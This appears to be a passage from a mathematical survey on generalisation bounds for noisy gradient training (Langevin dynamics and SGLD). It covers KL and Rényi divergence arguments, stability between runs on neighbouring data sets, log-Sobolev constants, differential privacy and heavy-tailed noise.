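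Mou and colleagues prove a version for sub-Gaussian losses, with $\ln\ln M$ in place of $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, where $M$ is an upper limit, fixed in advance, on the KL divergence. When they apply their general theorem, they drop an unspecified constant. They also assume the tail condition only on average over models drawn from the prior, but their proof needs it for each fixed model. Neither problem affects the bound above. In the same paper, they also obtain a bound that shrinks like $1/n$ by comparing runs on two data sets.

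If the squared gradient norm never exceeds $L^2$, the KL divergence never exceeds $\beta L^2/(2\lambda)$, however long training lasts. Mou and colleagues give the resulting bound on the generalisation gap as order $L\sqrt{\beta/(\lambda n)}$. If the prior variance $\sigma^2$ is held fixed, $\lambda$ shrinks as $\beta$ grows, so the limit on the KL divergence becomes $\beta^2\sigma^2L^2/2$ and the bound on the gap is about $\beta\sigma L/(2\sqrt n)$. For $\sigma=L=1$ and $n=50{,}000$, this reaches 1/2 at $\beta\approx224$, although Mou and colleagues' form appears useful for any $\beta$ well below $n$. Holding $\lambda$ fixed instead requires smaller starting weights as $\beta$ grows.

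The bound can be tighter if it uses measured gradient norms instead of a worst-case $L$. The bound on the KL divergence is then roughly $\beta/(2\lambda)$ times the average squared gradient norm over the last few multiples of $1/\lambda$ in training time. At $\beta=n$, this average must be below $2\lambda$ for the bound to be less than $n$, the number of examples. With a weight decay of $\lambda=0.0005$, the gradient norm would have to stay below about 0.03.

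### Why the prior has to match the weight decay

If there is no weight decay but the prior is still $N(0,\sigma^2I)$, nothing cancels the gradient of $\ln\pi$, so the data gradient $\nabla L_S$ in the derivation becomes $\nabla L_S-w/(\beta\sigma^2)$. At the start, the extra term has an average squared norm of $d/(\beta^2\sigma^2)$, so the bound grows with the number of parameters even if the data gradient is zero.

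This growth is real. With no data and no weight decay, the noise alone widens the distribution of the weights, tripling their variance by time $T=\beta\sigma^2$. This gives a KL divergence from the prior of 0.45 nats per weight, or about 743,000 nats for the Inception network, even though there was no data to learn from. Weight decay of strength $1/(\beta\sigma^2)$ pulls the weights in exactly as fast as the noise spreads them, so only the data can move the posterior away from the prior.

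The prior can also widen along with the weight distribution. A prior $\pi_t=N(0,(\sigma^2+2t/\beta)I)$ follows the same dynamics as training without the data gradient, and the formula for the divergence's rate of change keeps its form. The dimension cancels again, but the log-Sobolev constant shrinks as the prior widens, so the contribution of old gradients fades more and more slowly. Mou and colleagues use this kind of prior to analyse discrete steps without weight decay.

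### A constant gradient

To see how much the proof loses, let the training loss be linear, with the same gradient $g$ everywhere. Each weight then follows a Gaussian process. Starting from the prior, the variance stays at $\sigma^2$ and the mean moves to $-g(1-e^{-\lambda T})/\lambda$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)=\frac{\beta\|g\|^2}{2\lambda}\,(1-e^{-\lambda T})^2.$$

The decay bound has $(1-e^{-\lambda T})$ without the square. The KL divergence of the whole trajectory, compared with a run that has the same noise and weight decay but no data gradient, is $\beta\|g\|^2T/4$. This is an instance of Girsanov's theorem, which gives the KL divergence between two noisy processes from the difference in their drifts. With $\beta=1{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and $\|g\|=1$, the values are:

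| Training time $T$ | Exact KL of the final weights | Decay bound, rate $\lambda$ | Decay bound, rate $\lambda/2$ | KL of the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 48 | 49 | 25 |
| 1 | 200 | 316 | 393 | 250 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 993 | 2,500 |

For short runs, the decay bound is about ten times too large and looser than the trajectory bound. For long runs, it is almost exact, while the trajectory bound keeps growing. The two bounds cross at $\lambda T\approx1.6$.

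All of the slack in the bound comes from Young's inequality. The log-Sobolev inequality is an equality here at every time, because the posterior is always a shifted copy of the prior. Young's inequality is an equality only when $\nabla\ln(\rho_t/\pi)=-\beta\nabla L_S$. At the start, the left side of this equation is zero and the right side is not, and the two approach each other as the posterior mean converges. The bound on the rate of change of the KL divergence exceeds the true rate by $\frac\beta2\|g\|^2e^{-2\lambda t}$.

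We can reduce the early loss by splitting the Fisher information differently. If we keep a fraction $\theta$ of it for the decay, where $0\le\theta<1$, the inequality becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)\le-2\theta\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\pi)+\frac{\beta}{4(1-\theta)}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_S\|^2.$$

Choosing $\theta=0$ removes all decay and recovers the trajectory bound. Mou and colleagues choose $\theta=1/2$, which gives the smallest bound for long runs. The fraction $\theta$ can also change during training. In the example, starting with $\theta=0$ and raising it optimally gives a bound of 243 at $T=1$, slightly better than either fixed choice.

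The levelling off requires weight decay. Without it, and with the widening prior and the same starting variance, the exact KL divergence of the final weights at $T=10$ is about 2,380. This is close to the trajectory's 2,500 because the final weights still retain nearly all the information about $g$ from the run.

The larger trajectory divergence can still be useful because it also covers the run's intermediate points. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) uses it to bound the largest generalisation gap anywhere along a Langevin run, with an added term for the complexity of the set of points visited. Its bound does not require weight decay.

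### A curved loss

A linear loss shifts the posterior without changing its shape, but real training losses are curved and make it narrower, which changes which steps of the proof are loose. Once training has converged to the Gibbs posterior, $\ln(\rho/\pi)$ equals $-\beta L_S$ plus a constant, so $\nabla\ln(\rho/\pi)=-\beta\nabla L_S$ and Young's inequality is exact for any loss. Any remaining looseness comes from the log-Sobolev inequality.

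The earlier one-parameter problem, with prior $N(0,1)$, loss $\frac12(w-\bar z)^2$ and $\bar z=1$, shows how large it can be. The decay bound for long runs is $\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}(W-\bar z)^2$, with the average taken over the Gibbs posterior:

| $\beta$ | Exact KL of the Gibbs posterior | Decay bound for long runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 50 |
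| 1,000 | 3.45 | 500 |

A narrow posterior has a steep log ratio, so its Fisher information is large, but its KL divergence grows only like the logarithm of $\beta$. The curvature of the loss pulls the weight back about a hundred times faster than weight decay does, but the proof also assumes that information fades only at the weight-decay rate, which is $\lambda=1/\beta=0.01$ for $\beta=100$.

The bound here also depends on the number of parameters through the gradient norm, because noise in every direction keeps the gradient of a curved loss from settling at zero. With $d$ independent parameters like this one, the squared gradient norm and the bound are both $d$ times as large.

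### The same argument for Rényi divergence

The guarantee for a single trained model uses a Rényi divergence of order slightly above 1. Vempala and Wibisono prove that, when nothing pulls the weights away from the stationary distribution, its Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ falls at a rate of at least $2\lambda/\alpha$ (in our notation), compared with $2\lambda$ for KL. With a data gradient of norm at most $L$, the steps above go through if we apply the log-Sobolev inequality to the density proportional to $\rho_t^\alpha\pi^{1-\alpha}$. For training that starts from the prior, this gives

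$$D_\alpha(\rho_T\|\pi)\le\frac{\alpha^2\beta L^2}{2\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda T/\alpha}\big).$$

At order 1.06, the best order in the earlier single-draw example, the limit for long runs is only 12% above the KL limit. However, we have to use the worst-case $L$, because the gradient now appears as an average over $\rho_t^\alpha\pi^{1-\alpha}$, and ordinary training runs do not produce samples from this distribution.

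### Choosing a better prior

The Gaussian prior is convenient, but nothing in the argument is special to it. Let $\pi$ be proportional to $e^{-\beta U}$ for some function $U$ that does not depend on the training data, and suppose it satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\kappa$. The same derivation gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\pi)\le e^{-\kappa T/\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_0\|\pi)+\frac\beta2\int_0^Te^{-\kappa(T-t)/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla V(W_t)-\nabla U(W_t)\|^2\,dt,$$

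where $V$ is the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty. Dupuis and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off. The prior must have a log-Sobolev constant large enough to make old gradients fade, and it must be close enough to the posterior to keep the difference between $\nabla V$ and $\nabla U$ small.

A natural choice for $U$ keeps the penalty but replaces the training loss with its average over new data. In the one-parameter problem with examples from $N(1,1)$, $n=100$ and $\beta=100$, the two gradients then differ by $1-\bar z$, whose square averages only 0.01. The prior has variance $1/101$, so $\kappa=101$, and the average bound on the KL divergence for long runs is 0.50, compared with 50 for the prior $N(0,1)$. The bound of 0.50 is exact because this prior has the same width as the posterior. The smallest average KL divergence that any prior can give is the mutual information,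 which is 0.34 here.

This works because the loss is convex, which makes the prior narrower than the Gaussian and raises $\kappa$. For a non-convex loss, the prior can have several peaks, and $\kappa$ can be tiny. Li and colleagues assume that the training loss lies between $-C$ and $C$ and that the Langevin run has the matched Gaussian start. They prove that the distribution of the weights at any time in the run then satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\kappa=e^{-8\beta C}/\sigma^2$. With $C=1$ and $\beta=10$, this is smaller than the Gaussian constant by a factor of $e^{80}$, so the bound hardly decays over any realistic training time.

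The average loss over new data is also unknown in practice, so *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior* (2022) replaces it with the loss on part of the training set. The prior is then the distribution of a second Langevin run on that part, and the log-Sobolev inequality of Li and colleagues gives the decay in KL divergence.

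## Comparing training runs on two data sets

The prior can also come from a second training run on different data. If both runs share the algorithm, the starting distribution, the weight decay and the noise, their output distributions can differ only because their training gradients differ. The second data set is either an independent sample or a *neighbouring* one, a copy of the original with one example replaced.

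### Independent and neighbouring data sets

The mutual information $I(W;S)$ is the average KL divergence of the posterior $\rho_S$ from $\bar\rho$, the average of all the posteriors. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so for an independent data set $S'$

$$I(W;S)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_S\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}[\rho_{S'}]\big)\le\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\rho_{S'}).$$

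Futami and Fujisawa start from this inequality. A second run doesn't always give a tighter comparison than a prior that ignores the data, although they remark that it does. In the earlier one-parameter example with $n=\beta=100$, two independent Gibbs posteriors have an average KL divergence of 0.99. The prior $N(0,1)$ gives a larger value, 2.31, but the prior built from the average loss on new data gives 0.50. The mutual information is 0.34.

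For neighbouring data sets, suppose that replacing $z_i$ with a fresh example changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. The information $I(W;z_i)$ compares the output distribution given $z_i$ with the one we get when $z_i$ is redrawn, both averaged over the other examples. Averaging can't increase a KL divergence, so $I(W;z_i)\le\varepsilon$. The individual-sample bound then gives

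$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(W)-\hat R_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\nu^2\,I(W;z_i)}\le\nu\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

which is $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ for a loss between 0 and 1. There is no $1/n$ in front of $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ itself has to be small. In the one-parameter example it is 0.0099 on average, a hundredth of the divergence between independent runs, and both comparisons limit the gap of a loss between 0 and 1 to 0.07.

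The older notion of uniform stability also compares neighbouring data sets. An algorithm is *uniformly stable* if replacing one training example changes its expected loss on any example by at most a small amount, and the average generalisation gap is then at most that amount. If the comparison holds for every pair of neighbouring data sets, it also leads to a bound on the gap for most individual data sets. Li and colleagues give such a bound with an extra term of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms.

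### A bound that grows with the square root of time

Without noise, training on a non-convex loss can be very unstable. Mou and colleagues describe weights that sit near a ridge between two valleys of the training loss. Replacing one example tilts the surface slightly, and gradient descent may then move the weights into the other valley, far from where they would have ended up on the original data. With noise, each run falls into either valley with some probability, and the small tilt changes these probabilities only a little. It therefore helps to compare the distributions of the weights instead of the weights themselves.

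Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference, in norm, between the gradients of two examples at the same weights. The gradients of neighbouring training losses then differ by at most $\Delta/n$. For two Langevin runs with distributions $\rho_t$ and $\rho_t'$, the entropy-flow formula keeps its form, with this difference in place of the data gradient:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(\rho_t\|\rho_t')=-\frac1\beta I(\rho_t\|\rho_t')-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\Big\langle\nabla L_S-\nabla L_{S'},\nabla\ln\frac{\rho_t}{\rho_t'}\Big\rangle\le\frac{\beta\Delta^2}{4n^2}.$$

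The inequality cancels all the Fisher information, so the bound needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. After time $T$ the divergence is at most $\beta\Delta^2T/(4n^2)$, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the generalisation gap is at most $\Delta\sqrt{\beta T}/(2\sqrt2\,n)$.

Mou and colleagues do the same calculation with the squared Hellinger distance, $H=\tfrac12\int(\sqrt{\rho}-\sqrt{\rho'})^2dw$, which never exceeds 1. They differentiate it along the two runs, bound its growth by $\beta\Delta^2/(8n^2)$ per unit of time, and get a gap of at most

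$$\frac{\Delta C\sqrt{\beta T}}{\sqrt2\,n}$$

for a loss of absolute value at most $C$. (They write $L$ for $\Delta$.) Their proof drops a factor of $\sqrt2$ when it turns the Hellinger distance into a difference in loss, but the growth rate is twice as large as necessary, so the errors cancel and the result stands. A loss between 0 and 1 is a constant plus a loss with $C=1/2$, so the Hellinger and KL bounds agree.

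For example, with $\beta=n=50{,}000$ and gradients of norm at most 10, $\Delta\le20$ and the bound is $0.032\sqrt T$, which reaches 1/2 at $T=250$. Pensia and colleagues' bound reaches 1/2 at $T=0.02$, because it counts the whole gradient of each step as information about the data. The new bound also holds for discrete full-batch steps, by the chain rule.

The $1/n$ rate is harder to obtain with minibatches. With one random example per step, the two runs differ only in the steps that draw the replaced example, but the signal in such a step is $n$ times stronger than in a full-batch step. Mou and colleagues recover the rate if the step size is at most $\ln2/(\beta\Delta^2)$, which is $3.5\times10^{-8}$ in this example. For larger steps they use the probability that training has drawn the replaced example, which is at most $k/n$ after $k$ steps. At a step size of 0.01, this bound reaches 1/2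 halfway through the first pass over the data.

Li and colleagues replace the worst-case $\Delta$ with measured gradients. They compare the run with one in which an imaginary example, whose loss is always zero, takes the place of $z_i$. The gradients then differ by $1/n$ times the gradient of $z_i$ alone. For full-batch training and a loss between 0 and 1, the individual-sample bound turns this into

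$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(W_K)-\hat R_S(W_K)\big]\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\beta\sum_{k=1}^K\eta_k\,g_k},$$

where $g_k$ is the expected squared gradient norm of a single training example at step $k$. Their theorem has a constant four times as large.

This formula depends on the labels. Li and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits with various fractions of random labels, and both the measured gap and the bound rose with the fraction. With true labels, gradients become small late in training, so the bound hardly grows then. The bound was non-vacuous for a run on all 60,000 digits with true labels, which they stopped at 90% training accuracy. With fully random labels, the gap can reach 0.9, so a bound of twice the gap can exceed 1 and be vacuous.

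### Bounds that level off

To stop the growth with $T$, the noise has to erase old differences between the runs. *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) achieves this by running SGLD until it is close to its Gibbs posterior. The comparison table in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) gives the order of the bound after $k$ steps as $\eta k+e^{-\eta k/c}+1/n$. The $1/n$ is the stability of the Gibbs posterior, the exponential is the remaining distance to that posterior, and $\eta k$ is the error from taking discrete steps, which keeps growing. Mou and colleagues point out that the convergence time depends exponentially on the number of parameters.

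Li and colleagues avoid the wait by applying the entropy-decay argument to the two runs. The second run takes the place of the prior, and their log-Sobolev inequality for training losses between $-C$ and $C$ covers it at every moment. Old differences then fade at rate $\lambda e^{-8\beta C}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_T\|\rho_T')\le\frac{\beta\Delta^2e^{8\beta C}}{2\lambda n^2}\Big(1-e^{-\lambda Te^{-8\beta C}}\Big).$$

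The corresponding gap for a loss between 0 and 1 never exceeds $\Delta e^{4\beta C}\sqrt{\beta/\lambda}/(2n)$. This bound is lower than the $\sqrt T$ bound only when $\lambda T>2e^{8\beta C}$, a threshold of about 6,000 at $\beta C=1$ and $10^{35}$ at $\beta C=10$.

They also give a bound that uses the Gibbs posterior. Replacing one example changes $\beta L_S$ by at most $2\beta C/n$ at any parameter value, so the Gibbs posteriors for two data sets that differ in one example have nearly the same density. This difference contributes $8\beta C^2/n$ to the bound, and incomplete convergence adds $4C\sqrt{\beta C}\,\exp(-\lambda T/e^{4\beta C})$. With $n=50{,}000$, $C=1$ and $\beta=10$, the first term is 0.0016, but the second falls to that size only at $\lambda T\approx2\times10^{18}$.

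Farghly and Rebeschini measure the distance between two runs with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If a minibatch of $b$ examples contains the replaced example, the step adds at most $2L\eta$ to the distance, where $L$ bounds the gradient norm. Otherwise, both runs follow the same dynamics, and the distance shrinks by a factor $e^{-\eta/C_1}$. They prove the shrinking by coupling the runs so that one run's noise mirrors the other's, which makes the runs likely to meet. Only a fraction $b/n$ of steps adds to the distance, so it settles at a level proportional to $b/n$.

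The argument gives no contraction for full-batch training because every step uses the replaced example, so the bound grows without limit. It also requires the evaluation loss to be Lipschitz, so it doesn't cover the error rate.

When the weight decay $\lambda$ is smaller than the smoothness constant $M$ (the largest rate at which the gradient can change with the weights), $C_1$ contains the factor $\exp(2\beta L^2(M-\lambda)/\lambda^2)$, which is about $10^{78}$ for $L=M=\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. If $\lambda\ge M$, the exponential disappears, but the regularised training loss is then convex. Discrete steps add a term of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $d$ is the number of parameters. Scaling the step size like $1/(n^2d)$, which is about $2\times10^{-16}$ for the Inception network and 50,000 images, keeps this term at order $1/n$.

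Their more general theorem drops the bound on the gradients and assumes *dissipativity*,

$$\langle\nabla\ell(w,z),w\rangle\ge m\|w\|^2-b_0\quad\text{for some }m,b_0>0,$$

which means that far from the origin the gradient always pulls the weights back. The loss may have many local minima, but all of them lie within $\sqrt{b_0/m}$ of the origin. The bound is now of order $1/(n\sqrt\eta)+\sqrt\eta$, so it explodes as the step size goes to zero. This comes from the proof, in which one step can push the runs apart by order $\sqrt\eta$ but has only a time $\eta$ to bring them together. A step size of order $1/n$ gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt n$.

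Futami and Fujisawa remove the problem with small steps under the same smoothness and dissipativity assumptions, with a sub-Gaussian loss for evaluation. They follow the KL divergence between runs on independent data sets, but apply the log-Sobolev inequality to the Gibbs posterior, which is easier to analyse than the moving distribution $\rho_t'$. This leaves a constant in the bound that doesn't depend on the difference between the data sets, so it would remain even if the two gradients were identical. The constant disappears for strongly convex losses. It also disappears for bounded losses with weight decay, but the factor $e^{8\beta C}$ then returns. They also show that the training loss has light enough tails for such a bound, so one can use the same loss for training and evaluation.

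| Source | Data sets differ in | Assumptions about the training loss | Order of the bound for long training | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky | one example | smooth, dissipative | $\eta k+1/n$ | grows with the number of steps $k$ |
| Li and colleagues | one example | bounded, Lipschitz, weight decay | $1/n$ | factor $e^{4\beta C}$; continuous time |
| Farghly and Rebeschini | one example | Lipschitz, smooth, weight decay | $1/n+\sqrt{\eta d}$ | exponential in $\beta$ unless $\lambda\ge M$ |
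| Farghly and Rebeschini | one example | smooth, dissipative | $1/(n\sqrt\eta)+\sqrt\eta$ | exponential in $\beta$ and $d$ |
| Futami and Fujisawa | all examples | smooth, dissipative | $1/\sqrt n$ | log-Sobolev constant of the Gibbs posterior |

### The log-Sobolev constant of a non-convex loss

The main objection to all these results is that the constant $\kappa$ of a Gibbs posterior can be exponentially small in $\beta$ when the loss is not convex. The *Holley–Stroock* estimate gives a lower bound on $\kappa$. Let $\mu$ be the Gibbs posterior for a training loss between 0 and $M_0$, and let $\pi$ be its Gaussian prior, with constant $1/\sigma^2$. The density ratio $\mu/\pi$ then lies between constants $a$ and $A$ with $A/a\le e^{\beta M_0}$.

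For any $\rho$, write $g=\rho/\mu$. The KL divergence is a minimum over a free constant $c>0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)=\min_{c>0}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[g\ln\frac gc-g+c\Big],$$

and the expression in the bracket is never negative. So replacing the average over $\mu$ by $A$ times the average over $\pi$ can only increase it. If $c$ is the prior average of $g$, the average over $\pi$ is an entropy, and the Gaussian log-Sobolev inequality bounds it by $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\|\nabla g\|^2/g]$. Going back from $\pi$ to $\mu$ costs a factor $1/a$, and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\|\nabla g\|^2/g]$ is the relative Fisher information $I(\rho\|\mu)$. Altogether

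$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu)\le\frac Aa\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,I(\rho\|\mu),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\kappa\ge\frac{e^{-\beta M_0}}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a loss between 0 and 1 and $\beta=100$, the guaranteed constant is $4\times10^{-44}/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$, the weight decay is 0.01 and the bound on the influence of an old gradient takes a training time of about $3\times10^{45}$ to fall by a factor of $e$. At $\beta=n=50{,}000$, the constant is about $10^{-21{,}715}$. For a loss between $-C$ and $C$, the estimate gives a factor of $e^{-2\beta C}$, so the exponent in Li and colleagues' convergence time, $e^{4\beta C}$, is twice as large as necessary.

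Holley–Stroock gives only a lower bound on $\kappa$, so the true constant may be much larger. But $\kappa$ must still shrink exponentially in $\beta$ when the loss has valleys separated by a ridge. A log-Sobolev inequality implies that $\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(f)\le\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla f\|^2$ for any smooth function $f$ (the *Poincaré inequality*). Suppose two mirror-image valleys lie on either side of a ridge of width $u$, and let $f$ rise from $-1$ to $1$ across the ridge and stay constant elsewhere. Then $\kappa$ is at most about $4/u^2$ times the probability of being on the ridge. If the loss on the ridge is 0.1 higher than in the valleys, this probability includes a factor of $e^{-0.1\beta}$, which is 0.00005 at $\beta=100$ and $4\times10^{-44}$ at $\beta=1{,}000$.

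Convergence is slow for non-convex losses at low temperature, so the bounds that level off do so far too late to improve on the $\sqrt T$ bound. Bounds that need no convergence avoid this problem by a different argument. The model can still generalise well when convergence is slow, because two runs on neighbouring data sets can both stay near their starting valley and remain close to each other throughout training.

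### Rényi divergence and privacy

Vempala and Wibisono's decay rate for the Rényi divergence from a stationary distribution $\mu$ follows from a short calculation. Let $h=\rho_t/\mu$. Differentiating $D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^\alpha]$ along the Langevin dynamics and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu)=-\frac\alpha\beta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^{\alpha-2}\|\nabla h\|^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^\alpha]}=-\frac{1}{\alpha\beta}\,I(\rho^{(\alpha)}\|\mu),$$

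where $\rho^{(\alpha)}$ is the density proportional to $h^\alpha\mu$. By the log-Sobolev inequality, $I(\rho^{(\alpha)}\|\mu)\ge2\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{(\alpha)}\|\mu)$.

It remains to compare this KL divergence with $D_\alpha$. The function $F(a)=\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^a]$ is convex, with $F(1)=0$ and $F(\alpha)=(\alpha-1)D_\alpha$, so its slope at $\alpha$ is at least $D_\alpha$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{(\alpha)}\|\mu)=\alpha F'(\alpha)-F(\alpha)$, it is at least $\alpha D_\alpha-(\alpha-1)D_\alpha=D_\alpha$. Hence

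$$D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu)\le e^{-2\kappa t/(\alpha\beta)}\,D_\alpha(\rho_0\|\mu).$$

This rate, $1/\alpha$ times that of KL, can understate how fast the Rényi divergence decays. When the posterior is a shifted copy of a Gaussian $\mu$, the Rényi divergence of every order decays at the KL rate.

The main use of Rényi divergence between neighbouring runs is in *differential privacy*, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one record in its data. An algorithm has a Rényi privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ at order $\alpha$ if $D_\alpha(\rho_S\|\rho_{S'})\le\varepsilon$ for all neighbouring $S$ and $S'$. The standard accounting sums the losses over all steps. Each full-batch SGLD step adds $\alpha\beta\eta\Delta^2/(4n^2)$, so the total grows linearly with training time.

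Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021) proved that the loss can level off instead. Their result appears in a comparison by Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2025), in *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities*. The assumptions are a limit on $\Delta$, which one can enforce by clipping gradients, and a log-Sobolev inequality along the run. In continuous time, the calculation above gains a term for the difference between the gradients, and Young's inequality gives

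$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_\alpha\le-\frac{\kappa}{\alpha\beta}\Big(D_\alpha+\alpha(\alpha-1)\frac{\partial D_\alpha}{\partial\alpha}\Big)+\frac{\alpha\beta\Delta^2}{2n^2}.$$

The bracket is the exact value of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho^{(\alpha)}\|\rho_t')$. Throwing away the derivative in $\alpha$ leads to a limit proportional to $\alpha^2$. Keeping it, and following the solution as the order slowly increases during training, gives

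$$D_\alpha(\rho_T\|\rho'_T)\le\frac{\alpha\beta^2\Delta^2}{2\kappa n^2}\big(1-e^{-\kappa T/\beta}\big).$$

Altschuler and Talwar (2022) need no log-Sobolev inequality, but they assume a convex and smooth loss. Their loss grows with the number of steps until about $n$ steps and then stays flat. For full-batch training we can see why by adding a projection that keeps the weights in a convex region of diameter $r$. Consider only the last $K$ steps. When they begin, the two runs are at most $r$ apart, however long they have already trained. A gradient step on a smooth convex loss doesn't push two points further apart if $\eta$ is small, and the difference in data adds at most $\eta\Delta/n$. Each step's noise therefore only has to hide a shift of $r/K+\eta\Delta/n$, so

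$$D_\alpha\le\frac{\alpha\beta K}{4\eta}\Big(\frac rK+\frac{\eta\Delta}{n}\Big)^2,$$

and $K=rn/(\eta\Delta)$ gives the smallest value, $\alpha\beta r\Delta/n$.

A privacy loss of $\varepsilon$ at any order above 1 also bounds the KL divergence, so the generalisation gap is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ for a loss function with values between 0 and 1. This bound is 0.1 at $\varepsilon=0.02$ but weakens to 0.71 at $\varepsilon=1$. Both privacy bounds let $\alpha$ tend to 1, and we use that limit here with $n=50{,}000$, $\beta=1{,}000$ and $\Delta=2$. For a convex loss with weight decay 0.1 and the matched Gaussian start, we can use $\kappa=\beta\lambda=100$, and the gap is at most 0.002. With convexity and a region of diameter 1 but no weight decay, the gap is at most 0.14. At a step size of 0.01, this second bound is tighter than adding up the steps only after 10 million steps.

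A privacy guarantee covers every data set, including ones with random labels. An algorithm with a privacy loss of 0.02 must therefore have an average training error of at least 0.4 on coin-flip labels. So privacy can't explain why a network that can memorise random labels generalises on real ones.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Some researchers use a *stable* distribution, which has power-law tails, to model the noise of minibatch training or to add noise on purpose. The weights then make occasional large jumps. The tail index $s$ lies between 1 and 2 here, and a smaller $s$ means heavier tails. A distribution with power-law tails can't satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, because the inequality requires tails that decay at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

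Dupuis and Şimşekli extend the entropy-flow argument to this noise, with a fixed prior that is the stationary distribution of weight decay and noise alone. Their KL bound doesn't discount old gradients, so it grows with the squared gradient norm summed over time. For $d$ parameters and pure jump noise of scale $\sigma_1$, it contains the factor $d^{1-s/2}/(\sigma_1^s r_0^{2-s})$, where $r_0$ is an unknown length that measures how smooth the density ratio is. Roughly, then, heavier tails should help when $\sigma_1\sqrt d<r_0$ and hurt when $\sigma_1\sqrt d>r_0$. In two-layer networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation between $s$ and the measured gap changed sign at about 80,000 parameters. This fits the prediction, though they couldn't calculate $r_0$ in advance and estimated it from the same experiment. They also prove a version that discounts old gradients, but it weights the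 gradients by the squared density ratio, which is hard to compute.

The 2025 privacy paper by Dupuis and colleagues compares neighbouring runs and replaces the log-Sobolev inequality with a Poincaré inequality that allows for jumps. When the noise also has a Gaussian part, with variance $2/\beta$ per unit of time, they get for $\alpha\ge2$

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_\alpha\le-\frac{1-e^{-D_\alpha}}{\gamma\alpha}+\frac{\alpha\beta\Delta^2}{2n^2},$$

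where $\gamma$ is the constant of the Poincaré inequality. The force that brings the runs together is never larger than $1/(\gamma\alpha)$, whereas with a log-Sobolev inequality it grows in proportion to the divergence. If the gradient term exceeds this limit, the privacy loss may grow for ever. Otherwise it never exceeds $-\ln(1-\gamma\alpha^2\beta\Delta^2/(2n^2))$, which is of order $1/n^2$ and gives a gap of order $1/n$.

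For pure jump noise, the corresponding bound on the gap grows like $d^{(2-s)/4}$, assuming that a length similar to $r_0$ doesn't depend on $d$. The earlier bound by Şimşekli and colleagues (2024) grows like $d^{(1+s)/2}$. For a network the size of Inception and $s=1.8$, the first factor is about 2 and the second is about 500 million.

### Moving targets and jumps between valleys

If the weight decay follows a schedule, the Gibbs posterior changes during training and there is no fixed distribution to converge to. Xin, Zhan and Zhang (2026), in *Rényi Tracking Bounds for Langevin Dynamics with Moving Targets*, study how closely Langevin dynamics follows such a target. Let the target at time $t$ be $\mu_t\propto e^{-V_t}$, with $\beta=1$ and log-Sobolev constant $\kappa_t$, and let $f_t$ be the rate of change of $V_t$ minus its average under $\mu_t$. Then for any $c>\alpha/(2\kappa_t)$ for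 which the last term is finite,

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu_t)\le-\Big(\frac{2\kappa_t}{\alpha}-\frac1c\Big)D_\alpha(\rho_t\|\mu_t)+\frac1c\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\big[e^{cf_t}\big].$$

If the target is fixed, then $f_t=0$, and letting $c$ go to infinity recovers the earlier decay rate. We test the bound on a Gaussian of variance 1 whose mean moves at constant speed $v$. The weights eventually trail the target by a distance $v$, so the exact divergence converges to $\alpha v^2/2$. The bound is tightest at $c=\alpha$, where it gives $\alpha^2v^2/2$, which is too large by a factor of $\alpha$.

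Xin and colleagues apply their results to sampling. A generalisation bound based on these results would still need either a target distribution that does not depend on the data or a second run to compare with. Small log-Sobolev constants are also a problem for these results.

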